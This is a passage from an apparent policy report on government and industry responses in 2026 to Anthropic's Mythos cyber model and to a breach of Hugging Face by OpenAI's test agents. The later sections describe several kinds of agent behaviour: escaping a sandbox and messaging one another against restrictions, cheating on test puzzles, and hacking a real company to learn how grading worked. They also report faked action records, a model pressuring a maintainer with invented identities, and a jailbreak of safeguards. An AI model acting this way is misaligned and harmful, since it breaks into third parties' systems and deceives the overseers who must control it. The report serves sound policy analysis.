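The sceptics had a stronger case on the discovery of flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier when somebody has already chosen where to look. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The project's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

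Epoch AI also counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations. The total was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above in May. The increase could be due to a better model or to $100 million of free use, since an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which ones mattered.

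The other charge was that the warning served the company, because calling a product too dangerous to sell also implies that it is very good. Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, an article for Airbus's security business, told readers to look past the marketing to the operational burdens of such tools. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, thought the question was still open because AISI could not say how the model would perform against good defences. Anthropic also had another reason to want attention, because by the end of June it had filed confidentially to sell its shares to the public.

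Those motives do not make the warning false, and neither they nor the share sale would have helped a bank decide whether to repair its software faster. AISI is part of the British government and used tests that predated the model, and Willison thought its results supported the company's claims. AISI depends on companies for access, so its results call for some caution, but it published the model's failures as well as its successes. It did not test the claim about every major operating system and browser. The evidence for that claim comes mainly from the software makers who had to repair the flaws. On this evidence, Anthropic was right about exploits but may have overstated how new the model's ability to find flaws was.

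### Meetings and testing agreements

American officials acted before AISI had published anything. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks at the Treasury, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were among those invited. Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials before announcing it.

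The meeting was less dramatic than it sounded. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the bankers were already in Washington that day, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Hassett also said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out", whereas Anthropic presented the restriction as its own decision. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks that Friday. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a legal commentary, cites the private briefing as a reason to establish a formal procedure for such meetings.

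The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the two sides were in court. Administration officials took the warning seriously even though they had no wish to flatter the company, which is some evidence that they believed it.

On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American testing institute, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports the agreements against a background of official alarm over Mythos, but notes that they fulfilled a pledge from July 2025. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes them as renegotiated versions of earlier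 partnerships and reports more than 40 completed evaluations. The programme therefore began before Mythos, though the alarm may have hurried the companies along.

On 15 May the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority advised firms to repair flaws faster, check their suppliers and make sure their boards understood the risk. A note at the end of the statement said they did not intend to introduce new expectations. They also wrote that current models already exceeded "what a skilled practitioner could achieve", a stronger claim than AISI's tests on undefended networks could support. Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) links the statement to Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, who in April had called Mythos a major cybersecurity risk.

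### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump nearly signed a stricter order in May. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), that draft asked for 90 days of access to new models before release, and Trump cancelled it after the industry complained. The version he signed on 2 June asks for up to 30 days, and developers can refuse. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports, from an unnamed source, that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, secured the shorter period and the voluntary framework. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, also pushed for a clause that rules out compulsory licensing.

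In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump ordered the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days, where companies and agencies would share the flaws they found and decide which to repair first. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies were also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

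The order came with no new money, whereas Bush's bird flu strategy had come with a request for billions. Trump instead told the budget office to find out whether existing grants could pay for research on detecting flaws.

PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* overstates how closely the order resembles Biden's, whose reporting rule was compulsory. Sacks was an unusual policy entrepreneur because he used the policy window to rule out a policy, compulsory licensing.

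### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Ten days later, on 12 June, the same administration imposed a much stricter measure. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the two successors it had launched on 9 June. Mythos 5 was for approved partners, and Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, was for the general public. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

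According to Anthropic, the order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified software flaws and, in one case, wrote code that exploited one. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a safeguard that blocks the technique and passes such requests to an older model. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic warned that it was "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to such techniques.

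Nate Soares had predicted that warning shots would not lead governments to restrain AI companies, but this was a binding limit on two of the most advanced models in the world. It lasted only 18 days, and it was aimed at foreigners, although Americans could misuse the models too. It also shut out allies. Jones recounts in *AI, Mythos and the New Era of Global Cybersecurity Risk* that on 22 June the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly called for swift action on AI threats. Citizens of four of those countries were then barred from the tool that had done most to cause the concern.

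OpenAI faced a milder form of the same pressure. On 26 June it said it had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to vetted partners.

### European banks without the model

Europe's supervisors had to prepare banks for a model that those banks could not use. In the last week of May, the European Central Bank (ECB) called in the banks it supervises, mainly over Mythos, while talks about giving them access had stalled, according to ActuIA's *AI & Banks*. On 1 June the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on its own access, two months before it gained the legal power to evaluate models. The American ban on foreign users came 11 days later. Eurozone banks still had no access in early July, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026).

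On 7 July Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, wrote to the heads of the large banks, asking each for a plan by 31 October that set out staff, money and deadlines (Buch 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). She said banks should first protect systems that face the internet and repair flaws faster, then replace obsolete technology. She also urged them to consider AI tools for defence, with human oversight. On the same day the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, published a warning. It had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June (ESRB 2026, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*).

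Banks wanted relief from routine supervision in return. AFME, an association of European banks and other financial firms, asked the ECB to delay some security tests and cancel an annual questionnaire on computer risk, because both took specialists away from repairs. The ECB moved the questionnaire's deadline from September 2026 to February 2027. Other central banks avoided deadlines. Canepa, of Reuters, reports that the Bank of England preferred sharing knowledge of flaws to "issuing edicts", while Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve spoke of lighter supervision for low-risk uses of AI.

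### How much the model caused

The official documents do not name Mythos, and Buch told the banks that the threat was not tied to any single tool. Lawyers and journalists linked the documents to Mythos. A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* describes a wave of regulatory responses to models such as Mythos. Regulators rarely name a company's product in formal guidance, so the omission is weak evidence about whether Mythos prompted the documents. The ECB needed no new powers, because Buch relied on an EU law on financial firms' computer systems that had applied since January 2025.

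The April meetings are the clearest effect of the announcement, since officials held them within days and named the model. The European Systemic Risk Board's new rating may be another effect, but GPT-5.5 also came out between March and June. GPT-5.5 weakens the broader case that Mythos Preview was important, because it matched that model's first version on AISI's range. Without Anthropic's announcement, regulators would probably have faced the same question a few weeks later, with less publicity and no head start for defenders.

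The announcement had even less influence on Illinois's AI law, SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July, if the bill's number is a guide. Illinois numbers Senate bills in order of filing, and its legislative term began in January 2025, so a bill numbered 315 dates from more than a year before Mythos Preview. But Illinois legislators often replace the whole text of an old bill, so the final wording may be newer. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, so states were already writing laws on advanced AI before the announcement.

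| Measure | Who had to comply | What was left after 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access to Mythos models | Anthropic's customers | Still in place for the successor, Mythos 5.1 |
| American testing agreements | Companies that had agreed | Tests before and after release |
| British joint statement | Nobody, beyond existing rules | Advice only |
| Trump's executive order | Federal agencies | Voluntary framework due by 1 August |
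| American export order | Anthropic | Lifted on 30 June, with a right to reimpose it |
| ECB letter | Large eurozone banks | Plans due by 31 October |

Anthropic's own restriction lasted most visibly. Late in 2026 the company still described Mythos Preview as open only to participants in Project Glasswing. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a personal guide, says that Mythos 5.1 has no public sign-up and that organisations must apply for approval, while anybody can use Fable 5.1. The other measures depended on companies' consent or on regulators' willingness to enforce older rules. The ECB's deadline gave it the best opportunity to enforce them, since it planned to compare all the banks' plans and report its findings. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face four days after Buch sent her letter, so the banks also had a real attack to consider as they wrote their plans.

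## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and what governments did

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task on its own, using software much as a person would. OpenAI had given these agents hacking puzzles to solve inside a closed test environment and had not told them to attack anyone, but they got out while looking for ways to cheat on the puzzles.

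The July agents attacked a real company without being told to, whereas Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated network in April because testers told it to. The July agents did little damage, but OpenAI called its own accident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### From the first message to the disclosure

OpenAI's account starts in May, two months before the break-in, when the company began training several research models and barred many of the agents from using the internet or contacting one another. On 12 May an agent used an internal service that supplied approved software to leave a note asking the others for a missing file. On 26 May another agent reached the internet through the same service. An OpenAI team noticed such behaviour in late May, but the managers who handled the next problem did not know how much the agents were communicating.

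On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and it crashed. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the agents' messages, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had set up another message board. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

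The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and announced on 16 July, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose AI system it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

By then the agents had also begun attacking OpenAI's own networks. A security alert there on 19 July started an investigation, which linked the agents to the Hugging Face breach the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. OpenAI, the company responsible for the attack, found out days after Hugging Face did, and only because the agents attacked its networks too.

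OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It already monitored much of its other work this way but had not switched the monitors on for these tests.

### Limited harm, partly through luck

Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets. OpenAI later said that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its messaging system, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI's customers lost no data. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

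The agents were trying to pass a test. It had 898 puzzles, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the puzzles that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Many agents had already found ways to get the right answers by cheating, but they believed the grading software would also check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how the grading worked. The software did not check methods, so the attack did not raise their scores. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported three days after the disclosure that the stolen information helped the agents score higher, but OpenAI's fuller account contradicts this.

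An attacker seeking money or sabotage could have done much more with the same access, and Booth points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been far worse. The attack faded partly because many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the outside investigators could not establish. The outcome therefore depended on luck as well as Hugging Face's defenders, so the breach was a near-miss as well as a real, if minor, crime.

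### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and by the afternoon of 11 July these made up the great majority of agents using the board.

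The agents left a written record of their reasoning. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, often because other agents were already taking part. Some refused, and a few destroyed data to stop others from copying it. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators assessed contained faked actions, all on a small scale.

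The number of agents that never joined in is less certain. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, but the written report puts the number in the tens of thousands. If Painter's figure is right, about 7 per cent of the agents attacked Hugging Face. Most of the others probably never found the message board, so the fact that they didn't attack is weak evidence of what they would have done if they had found it.

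The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 of free access to the company's models. OpenAI chose the period they studied and could remove confidential details from their report. The investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the warning signs or the later attack on its network, so outsiders have only OpenAI's account of why nobody acted in May. The investigators admitted they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

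They had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes them admitting that they might not have noticed if it had lied to them. The counts of agents and messages come from stored files and are probably sound, but the classification of what the agents were doing, and why, depends more on the model's judgement.

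### The incidents that came to light afterwards

Other companies then searched their own records. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists what they found. On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. On 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

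These cases at three companies are less independent than they look, because the same start-up, Irregular, ran the tests in which they occurred. The Meta episode involved a flaw in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. The cases are therefore weaker evidence about AI models than three unrelated failures would be.

Later disclosures showed that AI agents had affected governments directly. Australia's prime minister said on 24 September that an OpenAI agent had got into a health statistics website in June, and complained that the company had taken too long to admit it. The next day OpenAI said its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, but it found no sign that they had compromised either. On 9 October Anthropic revealed that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false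 tip about an unsolved murder. Another, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department site after a practice form failed to load; officials processed none of them.

The most troubling case arose when Britain's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, the model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic disclosed this on 23 October and said the model was very hard to divert even after testers told it that it was dealing with real people. The company said its newer models were less likely to act this way.

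Several of these incidents predate the attack on Hugging Face, so the autumn disclosures reflect increased searching at least as much as a rise in bad behaviour. Specialists already knew about the problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR had documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions by May. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the breach felt like a big warning shot from outside, but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while."

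### Laws that did not apply, and new ones that might

US law did not require OpenAI to tell anyone about the breach. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest AI companies to report critical incidents, but according to Booth, only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the version the legislature first passed would have covered the breach, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened the bill. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but it defines these by harms such as deaths, severe property damage and disruption of critical infrastructure.

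California acted first. On 9 September Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state certify independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors (Lau, Frame et al., 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Legislators had introduced both bills in February 2025. The laws regulate the people who inspect AI systems, but neither requires developers to give them access. Newsom signed 13 more AI bills on 30 September, including one, unrelated to runaway agents, that stops employers from relying on AI alone to dismiss workers. In November the state published recommendations for a further law with safety standards for developers and emergency powers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

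Congress held hearings. On 30 September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a Senate session on "rogue AI", which Altman declined to attend. Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said that existing laws on negligence and unfair business practices might already apply, but that criminal laws usually require proof of human intent, which is hard to find when nobody told the system to attack. He urged strict liability for injuries, deaths and damage to critical infrastructure, meaning that a company would pay whether or not it was careless.

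Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. The most developed proposal in the House predated the breach. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill of 25 June, apparently the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would require companies to report incidents and hire independent auditors. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

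Some newer bills do respond to the breach. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed letting victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents that hack them. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. None of the federal proposals had become law by late November, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

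The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had more immediate power, because companies must answer its subpoenas. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October the FTC demanded documents on recent security incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic and, by the end of the month, testimony from Anthropic's executives. Sources differ on how much the breach prompted the inquiry. Baker Botts's *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes enforcement as intensifying after the summer's attacks, but Axios reported in September that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role. The commission relied on long-standing law against unfair and deceptive business practices.

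Private groups and states also went to court. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer access law, seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Florida asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without independent safeguards. A win for either plaintiff could restrict OpenAI more than anything Congress had passed.

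### Pauses that the companies chose

The companies themselves took the costliest steps. After the breach, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, paused a type of training for models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned training run. It reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". But it restarted the large run on 28 August, two days after publishing its account of the breach, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra the following week.

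In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run rival laboratories, endorsed the essay without making similar commitments.

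On 25 September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. Three days later it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had made large gains in completing tasks but did things that its testers had not authorised. No law required either step. *The New York Times* reported the next day that executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing in order to keep releases on schedule, so these decisions also reversed the company's earlier practice.

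AI companies that slow down together face a legal risk. Within days of the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Congress passed a law to ease a similar worry over Y2K, but no one has passed an equivalent for AI.

### The White House and the word "voluntary"

President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September, and on 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes a one-page document that promises internal controls on models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement.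 The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

That approach predates the breach, since the executive order of 2 June had already made testing voluntary. On 4 October the administration did create a new group of officials, which Trump named the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It promised a report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

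The Force then announced that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models, and assigned a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, to design a process for doing so. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the federal cyber defence agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. They include limiting agents' access to tools and networks and keeping monitoring systems out of agents' reach, two precautions that would have made the July breach much harder.

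The agencies also defined a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that bypass its operator's safeguards. This applies even if nobody outside the company is harmed. In an ordinary cyber security incident, the target is a computer system or the information on it, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. If a hacker tricks a model into misbehaving, the agencies do not treat the event mainly as a control incident. A "control near-miss" is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. The agencies invited companies to report both control incidents and near-misses.

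Hoefer suggests that these steps may prove more consequential than the earlier visa applications, and he expects a body of reports to show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. In Kingdon's terms, the agencies were trying to turn scattered events into an indicator. Hoefer also recognizes that a candid report records what engineers knew and when, which is what a plaintiff or the FTC wants to find out. Anthropic came forward on its own about the false tip, and the Philadelphia police still complained that it took about two months to detect and report it. Without legal protection for honest reports, companies may learn to write vague ones.

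The timing suggests that officials paid most attention once agents had touched the government's own websites. The accord came four days after OpenAI's disclosure about the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and the Force made its demand as Anthropic admitted to the visa applications. In 1997 the Pentagon's leaders had also responded most readily to a failure of their own systems. But Trump had already promised on 19 September to create an "AI Force", so these disclosures can't fully explain the officials' response.

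The reporting scheme still misses much of the problem. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that in June researchers at the University of Toronto had demonstrated a computer worm that ran on freely available AI models and adapted as it spread. A rule that covers only a handful of large companies would not apply to anyone who downloaded those models.

Axios reported that the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold regular talks. The two governments had first met to discuss AI in May 2024.

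The table below ranks these responses by how much legal force they had in early December 2026.

| Response | Who must comply | Did it exist before July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Evaluators and auditors who want state recognition | Yes, as bills from February 2025 |
| FTC subpoenas | OpenAI and Anthropic | The legal powers did, and perhaps the inquiry |
| Lawsuits by Florida and others | Nobody, unless a court rules | No, though they use older laws |
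| The Force's disclosure demand | Unclear, since officials were still designing the process | No |
| OpenAI's pauses and the halt to GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, for as long as it chooses | No |
| Amodei's and Altman's promises on evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own choice | No |
| White House accord | Nobody | Not the text, but the June order took the same approach |
| NIST, NSA and cyber defence practices | Nobody | No |
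| US–China dialogue | Nobody | Earlier talks in 2024 |
| FRONTIER Act | Nobody until Congress passes it | Yes, introduced in June 2026 |

In November the federal government did adopt a binding AI rule, to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. It came during a scandal over Nvidia's sales to China and was unrelated to the breach.

### The argument that hype leads to the wrong fixes

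Eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, the law professor Kate Klonick criticised the public reaction in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026). She argued that the breach showed how self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes, and that "AI went rogue" was the wrong way to understand it.

Much of OpenAI's later account supports her. The test environment was connected to the outside, nobody had switched on the monitors, and staff had seen warning signs for weeks. OpenAI also found that its agents were more than a hundred times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when it used the instructions and controls that its customers get. Heidy Khlaaf, a former nuclear safety auditor, told Booth that a nuclear plant would physically cut such a system off from the internet. On this view, a government should regulate AI laboratories like any other company that mishandles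 dangerous things. Talk of rogue machines also makes the product look impressive, since only a very capable model could escape.

But she wrote a month before the outside investigators published their findings. An ordinary security failure doesn't usually involve hundreds of programs recruiting one another, recognising that they are breaking the rules and trying to falsify the evidence. Peter Wildeford, who leads policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, doubted that even the best containment would be enough for future models. The two positions are compatible for now. Better containment would probably have stopped this attack, but nobody knows for how many more generations of models it would be enough.

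The fixes governments chose don't fit her prediction well. The October practices are almost entirely about containment and monitoring, as she might have wished, but they are weak because they are voluntary.

Her worry about self-interest applies better to the laws that companies themselves proposed. In October Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill under which a court could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The bill would have overridden some state laws, including SB 53. Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents companies had disclosed had caused harm on that scale. Critics called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and an Anthropic official replied that the company would revise the clause on state laws and reconsider the thresholds.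 Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had similarly complained that large companies could use safety fears to obtain rules that keep out competitors. But Anthropic had published the framework behind its bill in June, so the idea predated the breach, which gave the company an occasion to promote it.

### The competition with China

At the Senate hearing, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, argued against a slowdown, saying that China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught between the danger of China continuing alone and that of uncontrolled systems.

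Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, replied that a government that restricts the internet and social media so heavily was unlikely to let AI agents run loose in its economy. He had a point, since Beijing has every reason to suppress agents that act without permission. But China could keep its agents under tight control and still make them more capable, and Ernst was worried about their growing capability.

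The objection is also stronger against some measures than others. OpenAI's pause delayed its research, so a long mandatory one could shrink the United States' lead. Reporting an incident, or keeping a monitor switched on during a test, would slow a company very little. Having agents that break into other firms also gives an American company no advantage over its rivals abroad. The senators who cited China were mostly arguing about pauses, and that argument is a weak reason to oppose a reporting law.

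### What voters said

Many Americans were uneasy about AI long before July 2026. The Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that 50 per cent were more concerned than excited about its growing use, up from 37 per cent in 2021. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety even if they slowed development.

In an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike because of their effect on electricity bills and water supplies. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. These results don't show how much the breach changed opinion. Measuring that would require asking similar samples the same question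 in June and August.

Whatever caused it, the Democrats' win in both chambers matters to legislators. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats' plans include investigating how AI companies disclose incidents. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety, which intends to study the causes of incidents as they happen. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to widen its reporting duties, possibly without Obernolte. A Democratic bill would still need the signature of a president who prefers self-policing, or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

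### The warning-shot predictions

Nate Soares had predicted that governments would respond to a warning shot with meetings, studies and poorly targeted rules while development continued. Five months after the breach, he looks mostly right about Washington, which produced a hearing, a task force to write a report, a page of promises and some sensible advice. No government adopted a binding limit on advanced models because of the breach.

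Buck Shlegeris was less accurate in predicting that companies would keep using a model they had caught misbehaving. OpenAI locked a model away, paused training twice and gave up a launch that would have earned it money. But its first pause was short, and it released a new flagship model within two months of the breach. Shlegeris was right about the debate over motives, because the evidence could support both the view that the agents were merely cheating on a test and Klonick's view that the company had been careless. He had also worried that the people best placed to investigate would have the most to lose. OpenAI partly addressed this by inviting outsiders in, but it set the terms of their visit.

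Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that no event would make it socially safe to say that the danger was close. The events of September came nearer to doing so than anything before them, since the heads of three rival laboratories publicly supported the head of a fourth, who had called for a slowdown. Expressing concern was no longer embarrassing for the people who run AI companies, but it still was for some government officials. The laboratory heads did not agree on what to do, and the president called the warnings a hoax.

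The near-miss experiments suggest that the wording of the first reports matters. OpenAI told the public that the breach was a warning shot, which resembles the "almost happened" interpretation, but also that its existing monitors would have caught the agents, which is closer to "it did not happen". Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, chose the first interpretation. She gave her reasons in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence whose subtitle calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. Mother Jones quotes her as finding the episode "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That is one expert's impression, and the percentage is hard to interpret. Nobody compared officials who read her account with officials who read a calmer one.

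Altman had once argued that releasing models step by step would teach governments how to regulate them. In 2026, governments learned most from models that OpenAI had not released, because tests of those models went wrong. Hubinger and his colleagues had hoped that concrete evidence of misbehaviour would persuade sceptics. The transcripts gave senators something specific to discuss, and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told them, "These are our warning shots." Whether such evidence can lead to a law depends on the Congress that meets in January. If it passes nothing, that will support the unnamed executive who told Stuart Russell that governments would wait for a disaster, and weaken the case that evidence can persuade them sooner.
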